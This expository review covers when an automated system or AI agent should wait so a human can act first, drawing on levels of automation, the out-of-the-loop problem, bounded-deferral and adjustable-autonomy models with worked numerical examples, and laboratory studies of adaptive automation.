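# When an AI agent should hold back so a nearby human can act first

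## What it means for a machine to leave the first move to a person

Automated systems often work beside a person who could do the same job. Emergency braking runs in a car that somebody is driving, and a heart monitor sounds on a ward where nurses are already busy. When such a system detects a problem, it can act at once, wait in case the person acts, or do nothing. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined that choice since the 1970s, mainly in aircraft and industrial plants. The choice now comes up in offices too, because companies run AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can issue commands, change files and send messages without a person directing each step.

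Suppose such an agent watches a web service. At 2:02 p.m., the share of requests that fail rises from almost zero to 4%. An engineer is on duty and, judging by the commands appearing in the system's log, is at the keyboard. A new version of the software went out ten minutes ago, and the agent has permission to restore the old one. It could do so now or give the engineer two minutes to act first.

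Those two minutes are the *deferral window*, the time a system waits, after it could act, so that a person can act first. The *fallback action* is what the system does if the window closes and the person has not acted. Here that might mean restoring the old version, something milder such as paging a second engineer, or nothing. We need to know the fallback to judge how cautious a window is, since waiting two minutes before paging someone is far more cautious than waiting two minutes before changing the live service. Some systems have no fallback of their own. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an airliner collision-avoidance system that could tell pilots to climb, and they had five seconds to begin, but it could not fly the manoeuvre if they did not.

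The agent can act too early or wait too long. In a *pre-emption*, the system acts although the person would have acted well and in time. For example, the agent restores the old version at 2:02, when the engineer had spotted the fault at 2:01 and would have fixed it by 2:03. In a *missed intervention*, the system holds back, the person does not act in time, and harm follows. This happens if the engineer is deep in another job and never looks at the error graph, and customers lose their orders while the agent waits. A longer window makes pre-emptions less likely but missed interventions more likely. An outage shows up in everybody's records, but a pre-emption is nearly invisible, because once the agent has acted nobody can see what the engineer was about to do.

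### Waiting, asking and announcing

People use "the machine waits for the human" to describe three very different arrangements, distinguished mostly by what happens when the person says nothing.

The agent may send no message and instead watch for the engineer to act on the service. If a restart command appears in the log or the error rate falls, the agent stands down. It counts work on the fault as an answer, even if the engineer says nothing. But when the log shows no relevant command, the agent cannot tell whether the engineer is still diagnosing the fault or is unaware of it.

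Alternatively, the agent can ask whether to restore the old version and do nothing until it gets a reply. The engineer then has to stop, read the message and decide, at the moment when they have the least attention to spare. As Rouse wrote in 1988, in a passage Inagaki quotes, somebody with the resources to instruct and monitor an aid would "probably be able to perform the task with little or no aiding". The agent also needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes, or it could wait forever.

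The agent can instead announce that it will restore the old version at 2:04 unless the engineer stops it. It then treats silence as permission, so an engineer who has read the notice and agrees doesn't have to do anything. But the agent will also proceed if the engineer is away getting coffee and hasn't seen the notice.

### Levels of automation and the veto period

Human-factors researchers have long ranked such arrangements by how much of the work the machine does. The usual ranking goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles and manipulator arms. The table paraphrases the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992 and Inagaki reprints, and it adds the web service.

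| Level | The machine's part | The agent watching the web service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No help | The engineer finds and fixes the fault alone |
| 2 | Offers every option | Lists all possible remedies |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the two or three most promising |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends restoring the old version |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Restores it after a "yes" |
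| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Restores it at 2:04 unless the engineer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Restores it now and sends a note |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Restores it and explains if the engineer asks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform | Restores it and may or may not send a note |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Runs the service alone |

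Asking is level 5 on the scale, and announcing is level 6. In 1998 Inagaki, Itoh and Moray added a level 6.5, at which the machine states what it is about to do and then does it, with no time for a veto. The scale has no separate level for silent waiting. An agent that watches quietly until 2:04, then restores the old version and reports it, is at level 1 for two minutes and at level 7 afterwards. *Adaptive automation* is automation that changes during a task how much it does and how much it leaves to the person. Inagaki argues for it on the grounds that designers who settle only "who does what" leave out the "when", because a pilot or an engineer who is the better choice at one moment may be tired or overloaded at the next.

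Real systems also mix the arrangements. Inagaki puts an automatic ground-collision system for combat aircraft at level 6. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot does not respond. The pilot "vetoes" the machine by pulling up, so the system is closer to waiting for the pilot to act than to waiting for an objection.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than the steps on either side of it, because up to level 5 the person has the final say. From level 6 upward, in Inagaki's reading, the design breaks the principle of human-centred automation, which requires that a human operator remain the final authority. Level 6 still offers a veto, but the veto is only as useful as the person's chance of noticing the announcement, understanding it and reaching the button in time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*,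 a policy group's argument about weapons, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack it authorises, on the ground that human judgment is presumptively unreliable in less time. That is a low minimum, long enough for the engineer to cancel an action they already know to be wrong but far too short to find out why a web service is failing.

A single level of automation for a whole system is also too coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), whose scheme Inagaki sets out, split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and gave each function its own level. The agent could then collect and analyse logs with no human involvement while leaving the choice of remedy to the engineer. A committee of the US National Research Council recommended much the same division for air traffic control,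 where data gathering and analysis would be highly automated and controllers would make most decisions. Some experimental evidence supports leaving the last step to people. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots controlled weapon release, and the pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation.

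It is less clear whether the levels predict anything. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated part of an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor at levels 5, 6 and 7. By Inagaki's account, level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 the lowest mental workload, so level 5, which requires approval, was best on neither measure. However, the operators were simulated too, so the result depends on the times and reliabilities that the modellers assumed for them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces at all. It seems safest to use the scale as a vocabulary for naming arrangements, not as a guide to how long the veto period should last.

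### Reasons for holding back and for acting

The most obvious reason to leave the engineer the first move is that the engineer may know something the agent does not. The errors might come from a planned repair that nobody entered in the calendar. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates the *scene*, which sensors can observe, from the *context*, which is what the situation means to the person in it. The same error graph can be an emergency or an expected nuisance, depending on the context. The paper's model is conceptual and has not yet been tested, but the distinction explains why better sensors alone would not solve the agent's problem.

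Ownership is a reason to let the engineer act first, separate from what the engineer knows. It applies even if the agent is right about the fault more often than the engineer is. Restoring the old version may withdraw a feature the company launched that morning, and somebody has to answer for that. Jung and colleagues include among their design principles that people should be able to defer, reject or modify what an agent proposes.

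Interrupting the person is another drawback, and it counts against asking more than against waiting silently. Inagaki notes that on some airliners, if an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches a height such as 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since it reached the speed at which the crew committed to flying. The designers judged that the pilots were better off not hearing about the fire yet, even though the sensors had detected it. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a small trial in which some users welcomed frequent guidance from an agent and others found it exhausting. One called the most communicative setting "too annoying because I had to approve everything".

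However, waiting for a person causes delay. Every minute of errors loses orders, and some problems must be dealt with in seconds. When an engine fails on the takeoff run, pilots should brake if the aircraft is below a certain speed, V1, and continue if it has reached it. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to brake. Inagaki's probabilistic analysis of expected losses found that neither the pilot nor the computer should hold the decision throughout. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1. Close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), clearer displays did not improve the accuracy of decisions as much as shifting authority between pilot and computer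 did.

A capable person may also not have noticed the problem. The agent detects that the engineer is typing, but typing is weak evidence that the engineer is looking at the error graph.

Worse, each party may be waiting for the other. Inagaki gives the example of a driver using cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car in front. When another car cuts in, the driver assumes that the system has detected it and does not brake, but the system is still following the original car. The engineer on duty can make the same mistake by assuming that the agent is handling the errors, while the agent takes the busy keyboard as a sign that the engineer is. The opposite failure, in which both act at once, is also possible. At Nagoya in 1994, an Airbus crashed after the pilot pushed to descend while the autopilot, in a mode the pilot had selected by accident, made increasingly strong inputs to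 climb. For the cruise control, Inagaki proposes a display that shows which car the system is following. The agent could similarly post a one-line notice that it has seen the errors and will act at 2:04, which would briefly interrupt the engineer but remove most of the ambiguity.

None of these reasons outweighs the others in every case. The right choice depends largely on how fast the damage grows, how easily somebody can undo the action, and how likely the engineer is to act soon. With estimates of all three, one can calculate how long the agent should wait.

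### The out-of-the-loop problem

Another reason to hold back is to keep the engineer able to handle future incidents. People who only monitor an automatic system gradually lose their grasp of what it is doing and their skill at doing the work themselves, so they perform badly when they have to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of it and draws mainly on chemical and power plants.

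An operator who only watches a machine loses skill first. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed moves, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. This timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice when taking over. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they most need the skill.

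People who hand work to automation also lose awareness of what the system is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. A person assigned to monitor the system can't be expected to have followed it all along either. Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. An engineer busy at a keyboard is not in quite the same position, but may follow the error graph little better. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. An agent that quietly restarts a failing server every hour keeps the error rate flat, so the engineer never sees the trend that would have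 revealed the fault.

The deferral window is hard to set because the agent's own habits change how quickly the engineer responds. If the agent has handled the last fifty incidents, the engineer will probably be slower on the fifty-first, and a window based on last year's response times will be too short. Shortening the window because the engineer has become slow would make the problem worse, at least for faults that the engineer must still be able to handle.

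Leaving people the first move is only a partial solution. If faults are rare, people get little practice, so Bainbridge recommends regular periods of hands-on control, or simulator training if that isn't possible. Handing work back and forth too often also causes problems. Inagaki reports an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), with switches every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, in which excessively short cycles disrupted performance. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge sees no role for the operator. These failures need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that the plant should not be built.

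Evidence on how long a machine should wait comes from mathematical models, laboratory tasks, driving experiments, and the service records of aircraft and cars that can take control. Hospitals have tested delayed alarms, and software companies have written instructions for when their assistants should interrupt. In the newest work, researchers test whether language models can pick the right moment and try to train them to do so.

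## Mathematical models of how long to wait

Every minute of waiting does some harm, and waiting helps only if the person acts. Mathematical models measure the harm and the benefit on one scale, so a designer can find when another minute would do more harm than good. The simplest model comes from office software that has a message to deliver to a busy user.

### Bounded deferral

*Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) analyses a policy called *bounded deferral*. The system holds a message until the user is free, but shows it after a maximum time even if the user is still busy.

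The calculation needs three quantities. The first, f(t), is what the user loses by reading the message t minutes late. The second, c, is the cost of interrupting someone who is busy. In earlier Microsoft research, people put a dollar figure on c by stating what they would pay to avoid an alert. The third, g(t), is the chance that the user is still busy after t minutes, which starts at 1 and can only fall.

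Suppose the system sets the maximum at t. If the user is still busy then, the total cost is c + f(t). If the user became free at some earlier moment s, the only cost is the delay, f(s). Weighting each case by its probability gives the total expected cost:

W(t) = [c + f(t)] g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) [−g′(s)] ds

Here −g′(s) is the probability density of becoming free at moment s. To find the best maximum, differentiate W. Two terms cancel, which leaves:

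W′(t) = f′(t) g(t) + c g′(t)

The first term is the price of holding the message a moment longer. The second is negative, and it is the saving from the chance that the user becomes free in that moment. If users become free at a constant rate λ, then g(t) = e^(−λt), and the two terms balance when

f′(t) = λc

The system should therefore hold the message until the cost of delay is growing as fast as λc, then show it. For example, if a user becomes free after 43 seconds on average and would pay a dollar to avoid an interruption, λc is about $1.40 a minute. The message can wait until each further minute of delay costs at least that much.

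The condition only identifies candidates, because a point where W stops changing may be a maximum. Achlioptas and Horvitz concentrate on S-shaped losses, which grow slowly, then steeply, then level off. The growth rate f′ of such a loss rises to one peak and then falls, so it crosses λc at most twice. The first crossing is the candidate, and the designer still has to compare it with holding the message until the user is free, however long that takes. Achlioptas and Horvitz's algorithm waits without limit if there are fewer than two crossings. This shortcut is unsafe for other kinds of loss. If the damage keeps accelerating, for example, the only crossing is the best time to stop waiting.

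Achlioptas and Horvitz measured how long people stay busy, using logs from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days, between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. Each employee had written rules for what counted as "busy", based on the program in use and whether there was conversation in the office. The 4,803 busy spells in the logs lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and most ended within one or two minutes.

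The standard deviation of the spell lengths was a fifth larger than the mean, as one would expect from pooling people with different habits. The two would have been equal if the spells had ended at a constant rate. This extra variation lengthens the average wait, because a message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long spell than in a short one. With these figures, the average remaining wait is about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average spell. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, used the same data and treated the lengths of whole spells as an upper bound on waiting times. Each message waits less than the length of the spell it falls in, but the average wait can still exceed the average spell length.

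Horvitz and colleagues also replayed a week of email for two employees against logs of when they were busy. Holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut the number that reached them while busy from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. Neither employee experienced the delays, so the replay doesn't show whether people would mind them.

### When the question is when to act

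Bounded deferral is a model of when to interrupt. The user eventually reads the message either way, so only the annoyance of the interruption and the delay in reading matter. An agent that restores an old version of a web service does the engineer's job for them, so the model has to change in several ways.

The agent is now waiting for the engineer to act. A busy engineer eventually becomes free, but a free engineer who hasn't noticed the fault may never deal with it. The term c now stands for the value lost when the agent acts in the engineer's place, and it is negative if the agent would do the job better. The data are also harder to collect. A busy spell ends whether or not the system shows an alert, but when the agent acts first, the engineer's response time goes unrecorded. Statisticians call this *censoring*, and it complicates any estimate of response times.

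Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) modelled this kind of decision in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. They had built Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version had a fixed five-minute limit on waiting for a user's reply, and they turned to a formal model after it wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. A typical decision was whether to announce that a user would miss a meeting. The user nearly always knew better, but colleagues might already be waiting for an answer.

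In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has control for up to five minutes and then the agent decides. The 5 is a deferral window and the A is a fallback action. To calculate what such a strategy is worth, write v for the value of the person's action and a for the value of the agent's. Keep f(t) for the cost of delay, and let g(t) now stand for the chance that the person has not yet acted. With a window of length T, the expected utility is

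U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ [v − f(t)] [−g′(t)] dt + [a − f(T)] g(T)

The integral covers the cases in which the person acts in time, and the last term covers those in which the agent takes over at T. Scerri and colleagues note that differentiating the expression gives the best moment for the handover. With fixed values v and a, the derivative is

U′(T) = g(T) × [r(T) (v − a) − f′(T)]

where r(T) = −g′(T)/g(T) is the *response rate*, the chance per unit of time that a person who has not yet acted acts now. Since g(T) is positive, utility rises with a longer window exactly when the bracket is positive. Another moment of waiting therefore pays as long as

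response rate × (value of the person's action − value of the agent's) > rate at which the cost of delay grows

This is the bounded-deferral condition again, with v − a in place of c. After that substitution, U(T) equals v − W(T), so the calculation is the same in both models. Scerri and colleagues also allow the values to change over time. If the agent's own decision improves as it gathers evidence, the rate of improvement is added to the left-hand side as a further reason to wait.

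If the response rate is constant and each minute of delay costs the same, neither side of the inequality changes, so the larger side stays larger. The agent should then either act at once or wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues likewise find that an agent that has already handed over control should leave the decision with the person for as long as it takes, if the response rate is constant and costs do not accelerate.

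That result makes a two-minute timer hard to justify, because a finite wait makes sense only if something changes during it. The damage may speed up, or the person may become less likely to act at all the longer they stay silent.

### Two worked examples

The failing web service illustrates the first case. Suppose the engineer's repair is worth 20 points more than restoring the old version, because it keeps that morning's new feature running. The engineer takes four minutes on average to act, with a constant response rate of 0.25 a minute. As failed orders pile up, a delay of t minutes loses t²/2 points in total, so the loss grows at t points a minute.

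Waiting gains 0.25 × 20 = 5 points a minute. Delay loses fewer points than that per minute for the first five minutes, so the best deferral window is five minutes. The engineer will have acted by then in 1 − e^(−5/4), or 71%, of cases. In the other 29%, the agent restores the old version.

The table gives the expected loss for other windows, measured against an engineer who makes the repair instantly.

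| Deferral window | Engineer acts first | Expected loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.0 |
| 2 minutes | 39% | 13.6 |
| 4 minutes | 63% | 11.6 |
| 5 minutes | 71% | 11.4 |
| 6 minutes | 78% | 11.5 |
| 10 minutes | 92% | 13.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 16.0 |

Making the waiting period a minute too long or too short does almost no harm here. The serious mistakes are acting immediately and waiting indefinitely.

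In the second case, the value gap and the engineer's average response time stay the same, but each minute of delay loses 2 points. If the engineer were certain to be there, waiting would gain 5 points a minute and lose 2, so the agent should wait as long as necessary. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the engineer is away and will not respond.

The chance of no action by minute t is now 0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/4). An engineer who is present will probably act within a few minutes, so the longer the silence lasts, the less likely it is that the engineer is there. The chance that the engineer is present starts at 80%, falls to about 60% after four silent minutes, and keeps falling. The response rate is 0.25 times that chance. Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the response rate multiplied by 20 drops to 2. This happens when the chance of presence reaches 40%, at t = 4 × ln 6, or about 7.2 minutes.

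By then the engineer has acted in two-thirds of cases. When the agent steps in, there is still a 40% chance that the engineer was there and would eventually have made the repair. The expected loss is 14.9 points, compared with 20 for acting at once. If the initial chance of the engineer being absent were 60% or more, the agent should not wait.

The second example also shows how much the agent would gain by knowing whether an engineer is there. If it knew, it would wait when an engineer was present, losing 8 points on average, and act immediately when nobody was, losing the full 20. Its average loss across the two cases would be 10.4 points. Knowing for certain is therefore worth up to 4.5 points per incident. A short message asking the engineer to confirm that they are looking would be justified if the distraction did less than 4.5 points of harm and the message settled the question quickly.

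### Buying time

An agent may also be able to limit the harm from delay while it waits. An Electric Elves assistant could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes, which annoyed the other attendees but reduced the harm from the user's silence. The agent watching the web service might send some customers to a backup server. In the model of Scerri and colleagues, such a step does a fixed amount of harm and moves the harm from delay back to an earlier point on its curve. The step is worth taking if it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm it does.

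In the first worked example, suppose the engineer has been silent for five minutes and the agent can move the curve back by three minutes. The best moment for the agent to take over shifts to minute eight, and the extra time is worth about 3.6 points. Scerri and colleagues find that extra time helps most when the response rate is moderate. A very slow person probably won't respond even with the added minutes, and a very quick one doesn't need them.

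Users took an estimated average of about five minutes to reply to Electric Elves at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to present at a research meeting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a utility of 14.8 if the assistant decided alone and 41.9 if the user had the first chance to decide. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, the utility was 14.6 either way.

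Waiting indefinitely for the user scored −277 in the small-meeting case and far worse elsewhere. These scores depend heavily on the assumption that the penalty for delay grows exponentially. Scerri and colleagues chose this assumption partly because long delays are much worse than short ones and partly because it simplified the mathematics. With a steady penalty, waiting indefinitely could have scored best.

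In 70% of randomly generated situations with between 3 and 25 possible decision makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When delay did little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When delay did serious harm, the best strategy gave the most capable party a brief chance to decide before the agent took over. More complex sequences of transfers were useful mainly when delay did moderate harm.

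### Several agents and one person

So far the engineer has had only one problem to handle. Someone who supervises several agents will be slower to reach any one of them, which Scerri and colleagues listed among the things their model left out. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation.

Each agent in the model lacks one piece of information it needs to finish a task. A purchasing agent, for instance, might not know the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, the agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits for a reply. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If a search finds the answer first, the agent withdraws its question.

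For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. The first is the number of failures after which it should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. With a question pending and the person unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

chance of success × (cost of an answer + expected cost of waiting for the person) > cost of a search

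Wang and colleagues give a numerical example with a penalty of 1 for each answer from the person, 1 for each period of delay, and 0.1 for each search. The person is available in half of all periods, so the expected wait is two periods. A successful search therefore avoids a penalty of 3, and searching is worthwhile while its chance of success is above one in thirty. The records contain the answer with probability 60%, and each search finds it half the time if it is there, so the first search has a 30% chance of success. After five failures, the next search has about a 2% chance, and the agent should stop searching. Its reasoning has the same form as in the case of the absent engineer, because each failed search makes it more likely that the records do not contain the answer.

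The other threshold depends on the cost of sending the question. If the cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if the cost is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Six is more searches than an agent with a pending question would make before giving up, because an agent that hasn't asked yet can still avoid the cost of asking if a search succeeds.

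Giving an agent other useful work can make it ask sooner. An agent with nothing else to do loses only time by searching first, whereas a busy agent can ask and keep working until the answer arrives. In one example, one unit of extra work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also make them ask sooner. In another example, this raises the share of cases in which the person answers from 50% to 75%, yet slightly lowers the total cost, from 3.60 to 3.55. So the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

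When several agents rely on the same person, the loss from asking a question includes the delay to other agents' questions. Suppose two stuck tasks lose 4 and 1 units of value per period, and the person is available half the time. The person should help with the task losing 4 first, which makes the other task wait two extra periods on average and lose 2 more units. With more tasks, the best order is harder to find. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated separately for each task always gives the best order, because adding a third task can reverse the order of the first two.

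One proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Over 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of simple rules such as always asking. Language-model agents then carried out purchasing tasks with a scripted human. When the human was rarely available and searches were expensive, the policy's cost was 11% lower than that of a policy that ignored competition between questions, although results varied widely across the ten groups of tasks. When the human was always available, the policy saved little or nothing.

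The model covers only asking. Its agents never act on a best guess, so they have no fallback if the person stays silent. To apply it to the web service, a designer would have to put the slower response rate of a shared engineer into the stopping rule. If sharing doubles the engineer's average response time to eight minutes, the best window in the first worked example shrinks from five minutes to two and a half. This may seem backwards, but each minute of waiting is less likely to produce a repair, so it is worth waiting for fewer minutes.

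### Testing the assumptions

The stopping rule requires the designer to know the value of the action the person is likely to take, rather than the best possible action, because a tired engineer may choose a worse one. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess, defines the benefit of overriding a player as the expected result if the assistant chooses the current move and the player makes the rest, minus the expected result if the player makes them all. Both figures allow for the player's usual mistakes.

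An error in estimating the value gap can change the best window substantially. In the second worked example, halving the gap from 20 points to 10 cuts the best window from 7.2 minutes to zero. The loss from such an error is smaller than this change suggests. An agent that waits 7.2 minutes when the true gap is 10 loses only about 1.5 points more than one that acts at once, while an agent that acts at once when the true gap is 20 gives up about 5 points. With these numbers, overestimating what the engineer can contribute is safer than underestimating it.

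The direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of minutes. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a paper on raising early alarms about failing conversations and AI agents, proves that putting more weight on accuracy relative to delay never makes the best time to stop earlier. The proof does not require any constant rate, but it assumes an ideal policy that makes full use of the available information, which no deployed system can guarantee.

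The second assumption is that response times follow a fixed distribution. In a small video study that Achlioptas and Horvitz reanalysed, a program manager stayed in a busy state for 21 seconds on average and a software developer for 202. A waiting window based on their average would suit neither. Wang and colleagues tested their policy with incorrect estimates of how often the person is available. When the estimate was too low by 0.2, the average cost was only 0.74% above the optimum, but in the worst case it was 10% above.

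A constant response rate is also unrealistic just after a fault appears, since nobody can repair a service before reading the error. Suppose the engineer in the first worked example needs two minutes to diagnose the fault and only then begins to act at the usual rate. The response rate starts at zero, so applying the stopping rule moment by moment would make the agent act immediately. This would be a mistake, because a five-minute window has an expected loss of 18.4 points, compared with 20 for acting at once. The rule measures only the gain from waiting one more moment, so a designer has to calculate the whole of U(T) when the response rate rises before it falls.

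The third assumption, that the agent does not affect the person's response rate, is the most doubtful. An engineer who knows that the agent will step in at 2:04 has less reason to hurry.

Economists study this problem as a *war of attrition*, in which everybody wants a job done but would prefer somebody else to do it. In *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, Li (2023) derives a waiting rule much like the one above. A player keeps waiting while the chance that somebody else acts soon, multiplied by the effort saved, exceeds the loss from the delay. Here, however, the response rate results from other players' choices. If the others believe that a player cares a great deal about the job, they wait longer, and that player ends up doing it sooner. An agent with a known deadline is in the same position. Li's players weigh only their own gains and losses, but an engineer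 on duty also has professional reasons to respond.

In the first worked example, the out-of-the-loop problem could quickly reinforce itself. If engineers who are used to the agent take eight minutes on average instead of four, the updated window drops to two and a half minutes, and they act first in 27% of cases, down from 71%. The formula leaves out how the current window affects later response rates. The one-line notice that the agent will act at 2:04 has a similar drawback, because the engineer learns from it that doing nothing is safe.

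Paying people to stay alert may not solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if workers who check an AI system's output are paid only for the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping their effort above zero grows without limit as the AI improves. When the system is right 99% of the time, even perfect checking raises accuracy by just one percentage point, so the worker's effort has little effect on the result. The paper builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that human vigilance becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their finding for managers. These models concern checking, whereas an engineer who deals with a live fault gets more visible credit for it.

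People sometimes respond to a machine by doing more rather than less. Some users of Electric Elves began to arrive a minute or two early for meetings, in case their assistant classed them as late and postponed the meeting. *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors* reports an experiment in which a collision warning system changed how people followed the car in front even when it gave no warning. Their speed tracked the other car's less closely (coherence fell from 0.83 to 0.70), and the paper suggests that they were keeping an extra margin to avoid setting off the alarm. A response rate measured before a system is installed could therefore be too high or too low once people know what the machine will do.

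## Laboratory experiments on who acts first in a shared task

To study how people behave when a machine is ready to step in, researchers give volunteers a simulated job, let a computer take over part of it, and vary what triggers the takeover. Volunteers usually have several tasks at once. The computer can take over one of them, and researchers measure performance on the others to see whether this helped.

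### What prompts the machine to take over

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list the main triggers for adaptive automation. The simplest is an event, such as the start of an attack, which could switch on an aircraft's defences. But the designer has to foresee the event, and the automation switches on whether or not the pilot is coping. Other triggers are the person's performance, bodily signals such as brain waves, and a model's prediction of when people will struggle. A designer can also combine these. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain waves and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation accordingly. Alternatively, the person can decide when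 to switch.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested having a computer take over a task based on the person's performance. Sixteen young adults supervised a drone and a ground vehicle on simulated five-minute missions. They had to identify targets within six seconds, steer the vehicle past obstacles, answer radio calls and report when an icon moved on a map. Halfway through, after four icon movements, the computer could take over target identification. It never took over in one condition and always did in another. In the third, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the movements so far.

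In the second half of the mission, participants noticed 22.6% of the movements without help, 42.9% when help always came, and 57.8% when help depended on their performance. The computer's restraint can't be the main reason for the 15-point gap between the last two conditions, because they were almost the same in practice. The conditional help came on in 60 of 64 missions, at the same moment as the unconditional help, and under high workload it came on for everyone.

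The trigger was also noisy because it relied on only four observations. Someone who notices half of all movements in the long run would fall below the threshold in 31% of missions by chance. An agent that judges an engineer on a handful of recent incidents would have the same problem.

### Does the timing of the help matter?

Researchers can isolate the effect of timing by giving a second person the same help at the same moments as the first, regardless of what the second person is doing. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did this in two experiments with 40 students each, reported in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. The students kept a moving circle on cross hairs, managed fuel levels and watched for failures in an automatic system.

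In the first experiment, the computer switched the tracking task between manual and automatic according to the student's brain waves. Each student had a partner whose task switched on the same schedule, regardless of the partner's own brain waves. The two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, failure detection or reported workload. The only benefit was that students remembered instrument readings better when their own brain waves controlled the switching, and this appeared only among those whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency about automation. Only 36 students remained in the analysis, so that subgroup result needs repeating.

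In the second experiment, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. Their partners received the same breaks without having to decide when to take them. The students with the space bar managed the fuel worse, with an average error score of 183 against 128, and reported a higher workload, 73 out of 100 against 61. Both groups had the same automation at the same times, so the difference probably comes from the effort of deciding when to use it. This fits Rouse's point that instructing an aid also takes resources. Students who pressed the bar more often also tracked worse, but this is harder to interpret because people who are struggling have more reason to press it.

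### Who switches, and in which direction

Control also has to pass back to the person. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) compared five ways of handling transfers in both directions. Seventeen students kept two simulated reservoirs within limits while resetting gauges, a task the computer could take over. Overall performance was best when the computer took over the gauges after the student's combined performance on both tasks slipped, and the student decided when to take them back. But this gain depended on the gauges being automated much of the time.

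When the computer made the switch, students more often pressed gauge keys while the gauges were already automatic. These mistakes were most common when the computer controlled the switch in both directions. In a second experiment, Montgomery had the computer signal the student to make the switch, instead of making it and then informing them, and students made fewer of these mistakes.

That experiment also compared a trigger that fired as soon as performance crossed a threshold with one that required evidence that performance was continuing to change beyond it. The second trigger in effect added a short delay in which the person could recover. It led to better performance without heavy reliance on automation, although the secondary task suffered slightly. This result is among the most direct support for holding back in these laboratory studies.

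*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared automation imposed by the computer with automation it only suggested, using a simulated air traffic control task with 40 people. During automated periods, people performed better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to be a burden when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no sign of that. The comparison may overstate the benefit of suggestions, because people could turn them down, so the automated periods in that condition were the ones they had agreed to.

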